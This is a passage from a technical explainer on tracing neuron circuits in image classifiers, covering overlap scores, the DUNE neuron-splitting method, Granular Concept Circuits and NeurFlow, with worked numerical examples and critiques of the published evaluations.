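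The method then splits these groups by comparing where in the image the neurons are active. For each of up to 100 sampled images, it marks the cells where each neuron's channel is above zero and computes the Jaccard index of these sets of cells. If a car neuron is active in 40 cells and a road neuron in 60, with 5 in common, the index is 5/95, or about 0.05. The method again uses hashing and keeps two neurons together if they match on at least one sampled image.

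Park and colleagues found that the first stage grouped curve detectors for different orientations together, because the same photographs excite them. The second stage separated them, because each responds to a different part of the outline.

In a test of the final groups, people looked at example patches from six neurons at a time and said which, if any, belonged together. In most sets, five neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder. Across 3,374 judgements, people wrongly included the intruder in 11.8 percent of cases for the automatic groups and 6.1 percent for groups picked by hand. This is good evidence that overlap can find concepts people recognise. But when all six neurons were random, people still wrongly included neurons at a rate of 30.6 percent, so a person's ability to name a concept is weak evidence that a circuit represents one.

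Park and colleagues use overlap only to group neurons within a layer, and draw the connections between layers from learned weights and activations. Kwon and colleagues use overlap to draw the connections, so it has to work for neurons that respond to a part and its whole as well as for neurons that respond to the same concept. To compare locations across layers, a researcher would have to rescale one layer's grid if the two differ in size. The Jaccard index can also be low for a part and its whole. If a snout neuron is active in 4 of the 16 cells that excite a dog-head neuron, the index is only 0.25, although the snout lies entirely within the head. A better measure would be the fraction of the source (snout) neuron's active cells in which the target (dog-head) neuron is also active, which is 1 here.

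### Polysemantic neurons

The top inputs of a polysemantic source neuron span several concepts. For example, dogs, violins and oceans might each supply a third of the top 50 images for the neuron that responds to all three. That neuron could then share at most about 17 images with a dog-head neuron in the next layer, a score of 0.34, even if the dog-head neuron depends on it for every dog. The actual score would probably be lower, since the two neurons may rank the dog images differently.

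The overlap test can also make the opposite error. Two neurons may both respond to dogs and violins but share only violin photographs among their top inputs. If the query shows a dog, the connection between them passes the test because of violins, which aren't in the picture. Lowering the threshold, as Kwon and colleagues do, helps with diluted scores but makes this error more likely.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot split polysemantic neurons. Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's top patches into groups with similar content before grouping the neurons. DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, splits the neuron itself by tracing its top inputs to the neurons that caused them.

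DUNE collects the locations or patches that activate a neuron most. For each location or patch, it multiplies the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron being split. The resulting list shows how much each earlier neuron contributed. DUNE scales all lists to the same length and clusters them, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different earlier neurons. Each cluster becomes a subunit, which receives the weights that matter most for its concept. Weights that don't clearly belong to one subunit are divided equally.

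Suppose a neuron receives input from a fur neuron with weight 2 and a string neuron with weight 3. On a dog, these neurons' activations are 4 and 0, so their contributions are 8 and 0. On a violin, the activations are 0 and 3, so the contributions are 0 and 9. The two contribution vectors point in different directions, so DUNE creates a dog subunit with weights 2 and 0 and a violin subunit with weights 0 and 3. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their values always add up to the original neuron's value before the nonlinear function, and the network's output stays the same.

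Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. Their coherence score, which measures how similar a unit's top inputs are to one another, was 36.2 for the original neurons and 64.9 for DUNE's subunits. The best of ten other methods reached 56.9 but lowered classification accuracy from 84.3 to 82.9 percent. When three vision-language models judged the top inputs instead, DUNE came second to a method that reduced accuracy to 78.3 percent.

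A researcher could compute Semantic Flow Scores between subunits, so that only the dog subunit's top inputs count towards a connection with the dog-head neuron. DUNE works on linear layers and on convolutions with 1-by-1 filters, so it suits the feed-forward neurons of transformers. It is harder to apply to Kwon and colleagues' connections in ResNet-50, because each connection spans a block with several convolutions. DUNE also starts from top inputs, so a concept that produces only moderate activations gets no subunit of its own.

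### Concepts missing from the probe set

Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron for *Star Wars* in CLIP, a model trained on a large private collection of images and captions. ImageNet has few *Star Wars* pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet images are misleading about its concept. Its overlap with other neurons on ImageNet would be equally misleading, because it would depend on whichever photographs happened to come closest to *Star Wars*.

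The probe set can also create associations. The logits for "tennis ball" and "toy terrier" in ResNet-18 have a correlation of 0.51 over the ImageNet validation set. Bykov and colleagues point out that this could be a general property of the model or a bias in those photographs.

Results for text also depend on the probe set. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that single neurons in the language model BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. It attributes this partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the BERT study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

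The obvious precaution is to compute the overlap on several probe sets and keep only the connections that pass on all of them. Kwon and colleagues applied their method to bird photographs as well as ImageNet, but for the bird photographs they used a network trained on them. Their results therefore don't show whether the circuits found in one network would change with the probe set.

Bykov and colleagues generate each neuron's top inputs instead of drawing them from a probe set. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the neuron's activation. Two neurons are unlikely to have any generated images in common, so instead of counting shared inputs, the researchers measure how strongly each neuron responds to the other's images.

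Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the top inputs of neuron $i$. Each neuron's top inputs then give a pair of averages:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j)$$

The distance between the neurons depends on the angle between the two pairs:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}{2}}$$

If the fur neuron's top inputs produce average activations of 6 in the fur neuron and 3 in the dog-head neuron, and the dog-head neuron's top inputs produce 5 and 6 respectively, the distance between the pairs (6, 3) and (5, 6) is 0.20. If neither neuron responded to the other's top inputs, the pairs would be (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the distance would be 0.71.

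This measure includes responses outside the top 50, which the Semantic Flow Score ignores. The distance is symmetric, but the averages can also indicate which concept is broader. In the example, the fur neuron responds strongly to dog heads, but the dog-head neuron responds less to fur in general, as we would expect if fur is the broader concept.

Generated images look unnatural, so distances computed from them may differ from those computed from photographs. Bykov and colleagues compared the two versions of the distance for all pairs of ResNet-18's 1,000 class logits and found that the angles were largely consistent. The agreement may be weaker for the hidden neurons inside a circuit because, unlike logits, they have no concept fixed by a training label.

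### Activations below the top

With $k = 50$, a neuron's top inputs are the 0.1 percent of a 50,000-image validation set that activate it most. Kwon and colleagues start circuits from neurons for which the query ranks in the top 1 percent, or the top 500 images. The query may therefore rank 400th for a neuron whose concept the researcher infers from the first 50. If the neuron responds to something else in images ranked that low, the circuit's label will describe the wrong part of the neuron's behaviour.

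Bağcı and colleagues tested how well one concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole probe set, including weak activations. The original DINOv2 neurons scored 10.5 and the DUNE subunits scored 34.1, the highest of the methods compared. Splitting polysemantic neurons appears to make their moderate activations easier to interpret too, although DUNE bases the split on their strongest ones.

A more direct remedy is to compare all the inputs that activate each neuron. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) does this for ReLU networks using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. Kutomanov developed the measure to match neurons between networks with the same architecture, but it could also replace the comparison of top inputs in the Semantic Flow Score.

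The drawback is that a barely active neuron counts as much as a strongly active one. The chance level is also much higher. If two unrelated neurons are each active on half the inputs, both are active on a quarter of them and at least one is active on three quarters, so their Jaccard index is 0.33. The problem is worse for a convolutional channel, because a single positive cell makes the whole channel count as active, and many channels may have a positive cell on nearly every photograph. A compromise is to compute the overlap at several values of $k$, such as 50, 500 and 5,000, and compare each result with its own chance level of $k/N$. A connection whose overlap is well above chance only at $k = 50$ may reflect a few unusual photographs, while one whose overlap is well above chance at all three values is more likely to apply to the query.

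## Tracing the circuits for one image with Granular Concept Circuits

Granular Concept Circuits finds one circuit by starting at a root neuron and following forward the connections that pass the thresholds for both scores. Repeating this search from every root gives the full set of circuits for the image, which a researcher can study separately or merge.

### Choosing the roots

Kwon and colleagues start from root neurons, the neurons for which the query image's activation ranks in the top 1 percent of the dataset. Ranking the query against other images makes neurons with different typical activations comparable. For example, a neuron that reaches only 0.8 on the query is a root neuron if it stays below 0.5 on 99 percent of images, while a neuron that reaches 12 is not if it exceeds 15 on half of them.

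An image can have many roots, and they can lie in any layer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The blocks in these stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels each, respectively, for a total of 15,104 channels. Each channel has 500 of the 50,000 validation images in its top 1 percent, so a validation image has 151 roots on average.

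The three ResNet-50 images for which Kwon and colleagues give a count have only 11, 17 and 20 circuits, compared with an average of 151 roots. They don't explain the difference, but there are several possible reasons. About 20 of the roots lie in the last block, which has no next layer to trace. Others may have no connection that passes both thresholds. A root may also lie inside a circuit that starts from an earlier root. Its own circuit is then part of the larger one and may not be counted separately.

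For a broader search, Kwon and colleagues suggest widening the cut-off from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent, which would give about 1,510 roots per image in ResNet-50. This finds a wider variety of concepts, but the additional roots respond less strongly to the query, so their circuits may be less relevant to it.

### The algorithm

The published pseudocode covers the search from a single root. The version below also loops over the roots and stores the results, as Kwon and colleagues describe in their text.

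```
Once per network and probe set:
    for every neuron, rank the probe images by activation

For each query:
    roots  = neurons for which the query ranks in the top 1 percent
    stored = empty table

    for each root:
        circuit = empty
        waiting = {root}
        while waiting is not empty:
            take one neuron, the source, out of waiting
            if stored has no entry for the source:
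                set the source to zero and recompute the next layer
                stored[source] = all next-layer targets with
                    Neuron Sensitivity Score(source, target, query) >= threshold 1
                    and Semantic Flow Score(source, target) >= threshold 2
            for each target in stored[source]:
                if the target is new to this circuit, add it to waiting
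                add the edge from source to target to the circuit
        save the circuit

    for a single picture, combine the edges of all saved circuits
```

Only the Neuron Sensitivity Score depends on the query, so a new photograph requires new ablations but no new rankings. Two photographs can have different circuits from the same root because their ablation effects differ, but the overlap test gives the same result for a given pair of neurons on every photograph.

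Storing results saves work because circuits from different roots often share neurons. Each ablation leaves every other neuron intact, so a source has the same connections on a given query whichever root led to it. If ten circuits pass through the fur neuron, the researcher needs to ablate it only once. In ResNet-50, 13,056 channels are followed by another block, so one image needs at most that many ablations. Each ablation reruns a single block rather than the whole network, so if the 16 blocks take about the same compute, the worst case is about 800 full runs. The actual total should be much lower, since the search ablates only the neurons it reaches.

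The overlap test compares each target only with its immediate source, not with the root, so a circuit's concept can drift. The root might share 20 of its top 50 images with a neuron in the next layer, and that neuron might share a different 20 with one in the layer after. The root and the last neuron could then have no top images in common, even though both connections pass the test. A researcher could detect drift by also computing the overlap between the root and every later neuron, which requires no further ablation.

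### A trace by hand

Suppose a network has three layers of four neurons each, and the query is a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The first layer has neurons for fine lines, brown, curves and blue. Out of 50,000 images, the photograph ranks 210th for fine lines, 480th for brown, 3,900th for curves and 31,000th for blue, so the fine-line and brown neurons are roots. To keep the example short, assume that the second and third layers have no roots.

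Four scores are too few for peaks-over-threshold, so the cut-off for the Neuron Sensitivity Score is a fixed 0.20. The cut-off for the Semantic Flow Score is the average over the four targets, as Kwon and colleagues recommend. This average is 0.17 for the fine-line neuron, 0.155 for the fur neuron and 0.05 for the brown neuron.

| Source | Target | Fall in activation | Neuron Sensitivity Score | Semantic Flow Score | Result |
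|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine lines | Fur | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Connected |
| Fine lines | Sky | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0 | Too little overlap |
| Fine lines | Grass | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | Too little dependence |
| Fine lines | Eye | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Fails both |
| Fur | Dog head | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | Connected |
| Fur | Cat head | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.20 | Connected |
| Fur | Wheel | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.02 | Fails both |
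| Fur | Boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails both |
| Brown | Fur | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | Connected |
| Brown | Eye | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | Too little overlap |
| Brown | Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails both |
| Brown | Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails both |

The search begins with the fine-line neuron, and only the fur neuron passes both tests for a connection to it. Setting the fine-line neuron to zero lowers the sky neuron's activation by 1.6, but the two neurons have no top images in common, so the overlap test rejects the connection. The grass neuron shares 14 of the fine-line neuron's top 50 images, perhaps because blades of grass look like fine lines, but it fails the ablation test because it barely depends on the fine-line neuron in this photograph.

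The fur neuron becomes the next source and connects to the dog-head and cat-head neurons. Those two are in the last layer, so the first circuit is complete. The search from the brown neuron also leads to the fur neuron, whose connections are already stored. The second circuit therefore needs only one new ablation, bringing the total to three. The merged circuits form a graph of five neurons and four edges.

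The cat-head neuron joins both circuits although the photograph shows a dog, because only roots must respond unusually strongly to the query. A later neuron can respond weakly and still qualify if it accounts for a large enough share of the total fall.

The merged graph is also missing part of the dog-head circuit. The eye neuron may contribute to the dog-head neuron's activation, but the search never tests the eye neuron's connections because it is not a root and neither root connects to it.

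### Which layers to read

The algorithm needs a list of layers, and the choice determines what an edge means. Kwon and colleagues used the following:

| Network | Neurons | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Channels in the convolutional part | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | Output channels of each block | 16 |
| ResNet-101 | Output channels of each block | 33 |
| MobileNetV3 | Output channels of each block | 16 |
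| ViT-B/32, CLIP-ViT, Swin-T | Hidden entries at the first linear layer of each feed-forward step | 12 each |

An edge in VGG-19 spans roughly one convolution. In ResNet-50 it spans a block of three convolutions, and the channels between them never appear in the circuit. In a transformer, an edge runs from one block's hidden entries through the rest of the feed-forward step, the next block's attention step and the first linear layer after it. Because attention passes information between patches, a neuron's activation at one patch can affect a target through other patches. Two circuits with the same number of edges can therefore leave out very different amounts of computation.

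Kwon and colleagues chose the feed-forward step because earlier research describes it as a kind of memory that contains high-level, interpretable concepts. They did not trace neurons in the attention step.

### Forward from a root or backward from a class

Because Granular Concept Circuits traces forward, it doesn't need a class and can find circuits for concepts that have little to do with the model's answer, such as the sky behind an object. A search that works backward from a class logit keeps only the neurons that influence that logit.

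Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also explain single images but select parts of the circuit by their effect on the output. They train a replacement for a vision transformer's feed-forward layers, made of learned features that are each active on few inputs. For a given image, they use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influences others, add up the estimates over all patches, and remove the features that contribute least to the logits. This produces one graph per image, in which a background feature remains only if it affects the prediction. Their circuit for a school bus runs from colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid", through wheels and windows to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

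The drawback of forward tracing is that the search can end in a middle layer, before the circuit reaches the output. Even a path that reaches the last block may not affect the predicted class, so Kwon and colleagues have to test a circuit's effect on the logits separately, by ablating it.

A forward trace also starts partway through the computation, so it finds the later neurons that use the root's signal but not the earlier ones that produced it. If the fur neuron were the root in the dog example, its circuit would be missing the fine-line and brown neurons. They would appear only if they were also roots and their circuits were merged with the fur neuron's.

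### Published examples

Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits for a ResNet-50 query labelled "scoreboard" and drew three of them, which they describe as sky background, flags and clock. Only the clock plausibly belongs to the scoreboard itself. They found 11 circuits for a query labelled "window screen" and again drew three.

One circuit for a photograph of a peacock follows a blue pattern through the first four blocks of ResNet-50. The top images for its neuron in the first block show blue tones in general. Its neurons in the next two blocks respond to blue scales and textured blue surfaces. In the fourth block, the circuit responds to blue patterns on decorative objects, so the concept has become narrower but also less related to the bird.

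The method gave similar sequences in other models. In the vision transformer ViT-B/32, a circuit for a cauliflower starts with a round shape, for which the most activating images show a ball, a flower and a hot-air balloon, and continues to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. In a ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species, a circuit for red and orange starts with neurons that respond to part of the bird and ends with ones that respond to the whole bird.

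Kwon and colleagues also searched for circuits that several images share. They found a radiating pattern common to a daisy and a peacock, and a wheel circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Several images are unlikely to share a root by coincidence. If each of ResNet-50's channels had an independent 1 percent chance of being a root for each image, two images would share 1.5 roots on average and three would share 0.015. The chances are not independent in practice, since some images excite many neurons at once, but a root common to three vehicles is still good evidence of a common feature.

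They argue that backward methods may be unable to find such patterns, because the daisy and the peacock have different logits. But two backward traces can start from different logits and meet at the same neuron. Forward tracing has a clearer advantage for shared concepts that affect neither prediction.

These examples illustrate the method but don't test it. Kwon and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and showed only six of the 28 circuits for the scoreboard and the window screen. Their cropping also makes each neuron look more consistent. They enlarge the neuron's activation grid to the size of the image, blur it, mark the cells above a threshold and crop to the largest connected region. If a neuron responds to both a wheel and a distant sign, for example, the crop may show only the wheel.

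### Channel numbers that recur in ResNet-50

Kwon and colleagues label each neuron in these six drawings with its stage, block and channel number. The same channel number often recurs in successive blocks. Channel 1617 appears in all three blocks of the fourth stage, and channel 861 appears in four consecutive blocks of the third. Of the 38 labelled neurons, 26 have the same channel number as a labelled neuron in an adjacent block. A fourth-stage block has 2,048 channels, so a target chosen at random from one would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of sharing its source's channel number.

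Farvardin and Chapman (2026) point out in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* that ordinary convolutional layers do not preserve the order of channels, so a concept in channel $i$ of one layer is very unlikely to be in channel $i$ of the next.

ResNet-50's skip connections could explain the pattern, although this is an inference from the architecture and not a result that Kwon and colleagues report. A skip connection adds a block's input to the output of its convolutions, channel by channel. As He and colleagues define it, channel $c$ of the block's output is

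$$y_c = \text{ReLU}(x_c + F_c(x))$$

where $x_c$ is the same channel of the input and $F_c(x)$ is what the convolutions add to it. Every other output channel depends on $x_c$ only through the convolutions, while channel $c$ also receives it directly.

This could raise the Neuron Sensitivity Score. Suppose $x_c$ is 4 and the convolutions add 1, so the output is 5. Setting $x_c$ to zero removes the 4 and might also reduce the convolutions' contribution to 0.9, so the output falls by 4.1. If the other 1,023 channels in a third-stage block fall by 0.004 each, channel $c$ scores 0.50 and each of the others scores about 0.0005.

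Skip connections could raise the Semantic Flow Score for the same pair. If $F_c(x)$ varies little across images compared with $x_c$, the output ranks the images in nearly the same order as the input, and the two neurons share most of their top images. The same-numbered channel would then be more likely to pass both tests for the same reason, so passing both would be weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

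Findings from networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 support this explanation. He and colleagues found that layers in their residual networks generally contributed less than those in comparable networks without skip connections, and that layers in deeper networks contributed even less.

In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) compared the nine images that most strongly activated the same channel in successive blocks of ResNet-50. Within a stage, channels often responded to the same concept or a more precise version of it. For one channel in the last stage, the top nine images included one tandem bicycle in the first block, six in the second and nine in the third. In AlexNet, an older network without skip connections, few pairs of channels from the fourth and fifth convolutional layers shared more than one top image.

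The tandem bicycles also show that a channel's top images can change substantially from block to block even though its index stays the same. Given those counts, the first two blocks could share at most four of their top nine images, and the last two at most six. Even so, four shared images would give a Semantic Flow Score of 0.44 at $k = 9$, far above what is expected by chance.

The first block of each later stage is a natural test because the number of channels doubles there. The skip connection has to mix the input channels to produce the larger number, so channel 60 before the boundary has no special link to channel 60 after it. Chu and colleagues found no obvious matches by number across these boundaries. Consistent with this, the circuit drawings show channel 450 in the last two blocks of the third stage but no labelled neuron with that number in the fourth.

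However, skip connections do not always preserve a channel's concept. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) studied a smaller network of the same family. For each channel, Longon generated one image to strongly excite the block's input and another to strongly excite the convolutions' contribution, then compared how strongly the output responded to each. Some channels mainly passed on the input, some replaced it with a new feature, and others mixed the two. Replacement dominated in the first block of each stage studied, as expected, but also in the network's final block.

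That last result seems to conflict with the circuit drawings, in which many numbers recur up to ResNet-50's final block. The numbers may recur partly because the old and new features are alike. In the final block of ResNet-18, Longon found signs that they had converged, which would make the input redundant. The source and target could then share many top images even if the target no longer relied much on the source.

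Recurring channel numbers can also reflect real computation. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) identified channels whose input responds to a small version of a pattern and whose convolutions respond to a larger version, so that the sum of the two responds to both. In one block, 46 of 256 channels met the criteria. The input and the convolutions had no top images in common, but the top images of the sum often included some from each. An edge between such channels would correctly show that the target uses the source but leave out the larger pattern the block adds.

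In a ResNet circuit, an edge between two channels with the same number may mean only that the skip connection carried a signal forward. A chain of four such edges is therefore weak evidence that the network built a concept in four steps. To check whether the convolutions contributed, a researcher could set the source channel to zero only where it enters them and leave the skip connection intact. Any remaining drop in the target's activation would come from computation inside the block.

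Repeating the count in VGG-19, which has no skip connections, would test this explanation. If channel numbers recurred there as often as in ResNet-50, skip connections could not be the cause. The pattern should also be absent in transformers, because their skip connections don't directly link the hidden entries of one feed-forward step to those of the next.

### Concepts spread over several circuits

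Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the network may distribute a single concept over several circuits, especially with strict thresholds, so the 17 circuits for the scoreboard may not represent 17 concepts. If the fine-line neuron in the dog example had just missed the threshold for fur, its circuit would have ended immediately, and the circuit from the brown neuron would have appeared to be the only one involving fur. Merging the circuits puts the parts in one graph but removes the separation between concepts that the method is meant to provide.

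They also say, as a limitation, that some strong connections may remain hard to interpret, because the scores measure relationships inside the model rather than similarity as people see it. The overlap test removes many such connections, but two neurons can share top images for a reason that people can't identify from the images.

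## Tracing the circuit for one class with NeurFlow

NeurFlow traces backward from a class logit. Cao and colleagues combine dependence and shared top inputs in a single measure, which compares one neuron's top inputs before and after an ablation in the layer below. Kwon and colleagues test the two separately.

### Overlap lost under ablation

The probe set consists of patches, which are crops of the photographs that the network assigns to the class. Let $V_a$ be the $k$ patches that activate neuron $a$ most, which Cao and colleagues call the neuron's concept. Now remove a set $S$ of neurons from the layer below, recompute the activation of $a$ on every patch, and let $V_a^{\overline{S}}$ be the new top $k$. The core concept neurons of $a$, or core neurons for short, are the set of at most $\tau$ neurons whose removal leaves the fewest old patches in the new list:

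$$S_a = \underset{|S| \le \tau}{\arg\min}\ \left|V_a^{\overline{S}} \cap V_a\right|$$

The default settings are $k = 50$ and $\tau = 16$.

In a small example, the dog-head neuron has eight patches and $k = 5$. Its activation is the sum of contributions from four neurons in the layer below. The fur and eye neurons raise it by amounts that vary from patch to patch, and a contrast neuron adds 3 on every patch. A human-face neuron lowers it but is active only on patch H, which shows a dog next to its owner.

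| Patch | Intact | Fur off | Eye off | Contrast off | Human face off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| F | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| H | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Top five | A, B, C, D, E | C, E, F, G, A | A, B, D, C, G | A, B, C, D, E | A, H, B, C, D |
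| Old patches kept | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Removing the fur neuron leaves only three of the original five patches, so with $\tau = 1$ the fur neuron is the core neuron.

Lost overlap counts inhibition, unlike the Neuron Sensitivity Score. Removing the human-face neuron moves patch H into the top five and pushes out patch E. The contrast neuron has no measured influence because removing it lowers every activation by 3 without changing their order. Lost overlap therefore measures a source's effect on which patches activate the target most, not its effect on how strongly the target responds.

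This can hide important neurons because all the patches come from one class. If every patch showed the same amount of fur, removing the neuron that detects fur would not change the ranking, even if fur distinguishes dogs from other classes.

The definition also doesn't compare the source's top patches with the target's, so an edge in NeurFlow represents influence, not shared meaning. If removing a sky neuron reordered the dog-head neuron's patches, the sky neuron could become a core neuron, even though it would fail the overlap test in Granular Concept Circuits.

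### Replacing the search with integrated gradients

There are about $4 \times 10^{39}$ ways to choose 16 of the 2,048 output channels in the last block of ResNet-50, so testing every set is impossible. Even testing the channels one at a time, by removing each in turn, requires about 5.1 million runs of the next layer for 2,500 patches, although the same runs can be used for every target in that layer.

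Cao and colleagues instead estimate each source's influence with integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method to divide a network's output among its input features. It takes the average gradient between a baseline, such as a black image, and the actual input, and multiplies it by the difference between the two. In NeurFlow, the "input" is the layer below the target neuron and the baseline is zero. The importance score of source $s_i$ for target $a$ is

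$$T(a, s_i, V_a) = \sum_{v \in V_a} \sum_{x,\,y} x \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y\left(\frac{n}{N}x\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here $v$ runs over the target's top patches, $x$ over the cells of the source's grid, and $y$ over the cells of the target's grid. The last sum, divided by $N$, is the average gradient over $N$ equal steps from zero to the actual activation. Multiplying this average by $x$ estimates how much of the target's activation comes from that cell.

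Averaging gradients avoids the problem of zero gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at $x = 2$. Integrated gradients still give 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 50, close to the true change of 1. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the true value, and Cao and colleagues use 50 steps. With 50 patches, each target requires 2,500 gradient computations, which score all its sources at once.

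NeurFlow then selects the $\tau$ sources with the largest absolute scores, which can include strong inhibitors. It always selects $\tau$ neurons, although the definition allows fewer. With $\tau = 16$, for example, it selects 16 neurons even for a target that depends on only three.

Integrated gradients can differ from ablation when sources interact. Suppose a target computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Setting either source to zero reduces the target from 1 to 0, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients attribute the whole change to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the entire path.

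The score can disagree with the definition even without interactions. In the dog-head example, the target is a plain sum, so integrated gradients recover each contribution exactly. Added up over the original top five patches, the scores are:

| Source | Importance score | Old patches lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 25 | 2 |
| Eye | 16 | 1 |
| Contrast | 15 | 0 |
| Human face | 0 | 1 |

With $\tau = 1$, both measures select the fur neuron. With $\tau = 3$, the score also selects the contrast neuron, even though removing it changes nothing. This neuron scores highly only because the baseline is zero rather than its mean activation. The score omits the human-face neuron, whose removal changes the list. That neuron's inhibition keeps the patches it responds to out of the list, so it is inactive on the top patches and gets no score. Including patches from outside the top $k$ in the score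 would reveal it.

Some inhibitors are missing even from the full probe set. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that favours "Irish setter" partly because the snout of another breed is absent. Photographs of setters rarely contain that snout, so attributions computed on them can't show its effect. Hesse and colleagues also compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, and the same change would suit NeurFlow.

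### From crops to a labelled circuit

Cao and colleagues crop each photograph at 100, 50 and 25 percent of its original dimensions. They slide the crop window by half its width each time, which should give 1, 9 and 49 crops, or 59 per photograph. The roughly 2,500 patches therefore come from about 42 photographs. Neurons in lower layers often respond most to the small crops and those in higher layers to the large ones, as we would expect if simple features come first. Because neighbouring crops overlap, one dog's eye can supply several of a neuron's top 50 patches, so the list may have less variety than 50 separate images would.

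NeurFlow starts at the class logit and finds its core neurons in the layer below. It then treats each of these neurons as a target and repeats the process down to the lowest layer chosen. With $\tau = 16$, the circuit can have 16 neurons in the first layer it reaches, 256 in the second and 4,096 in the third, and 4,096 is more than any block of ResNet-50 has. The circuit stays small only if many targets share core neurons.

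For every target, NeurFlow sorts the top patches into what Cao and colleagues call semantic groups. It represents each patch by the average activation of every channel in the layer below, then applies agglomerative clustering, which starts with each patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when patches lie close to their own cluster and far from the others.

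Each source then gets a separate edge to each of the target's groups. If $V_{a,j}$ is the $j$-th group of neuron $a$, the weight is

$$w(a, s_i, V_{a,j}) = \frac{T(a, s_i, V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s \in S_a} \left|T(a, s, V_{a,j})\right|}$$

The weight is the source's share of the total importance for that group, with a minus sign for inhibition. In the example, patches A, B and D owe most of their activation to fur, and patches C and E to eyes. Suppose these are the two groups, and the core neurons are fur and eye. The fur neuron's scores are 24 and 1, and the eye neuron's are 3 and 13:

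| Source | Weight for A, B, D | Weight for C, E | Weight without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Eye | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The separate weights show that the dog-head neuron relies on fur for some patches and on eyes for others. With a single weight per source, the neuron would appear to always rely on a mixture of the two.

NeurFlow next groups the neurons. It averages the activation vectors of the patches in each semantic group and clusters these averages across all the core neurons. Two neurons are in the same group if at least one semantic group of each falls in the same cluster, so a neuron can be in several neuron groups. The weight between two neuron groups is the sum of the weights between their members, so ten weak neurons can outweigh one strong neuron.

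Finally, GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, labels the groups. In a prompt included in their appendix, Cao and colleagues ask it to identify the visual features a set of patches shares and write a caption of one or two sentences. The model may ignore outliers, which can make a mixed group look more consistent than it is. In a further prompt, they ask how lower-level groups produce a higher-level one. They tell the model in advance that the lower-level features "combine to form" the higher one, although it may answer that nothing matches. They illustrate the captions with the class "great white shark" but don't measure their accuracy. The model's description of how features combine is therefore an interpretation of the pictures, and only the edge weights measure the network's computation.

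### How well the approximation works

Cao and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set to test the core neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The tests in this section concern the core neurons' influence on a single target neuron. In separate tests, the researchers masked the core neurons or kept only them to see the effect on the network's predictions.

They first compared core neurons with random sets. For $\tau$ of 10, 30 and 50, they chose 50 target neurons from ten classes and drew 100 random sets of the same size for each neuron, giving 15,000 comparisons per layer in each network. In every layer tested, removing the core neurons left less of the original top 50, on average, than removing a random set. Removing a random set left less in only a few cases, and by a negligible margin.

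Beating random sets is weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' claim that the core neurons are near-optimal. A random 10 of 1,024 neurons includes, on average, only 0.1 of the 10 most influential ones, so the set NeurFlow finds could beat random sets and be much worse than the best possible set.

A researcher could make an exact search feasible by shortlisting the 20 highest-scoring sources and testing all 15,504 sets of five. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons in language models from three families. Several different subsets were sufficient for the same behaviour, and zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Similarly, several sets might be equally good core neurons under NeurFlow's definition, which provides no way to choose between them.

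Cao and colleagues next tested whether importance scores predict how much overlap is lost when source neurons are removed. They took ten target neurons, each from a different class, and removed 500 random combinations of 1 to 50 source neurons. They correlated the remaining overlap with the sum of the removed neurons' absolute scores. When a single neuron was removed, the absolute correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation weakened as more neurons were removed together.

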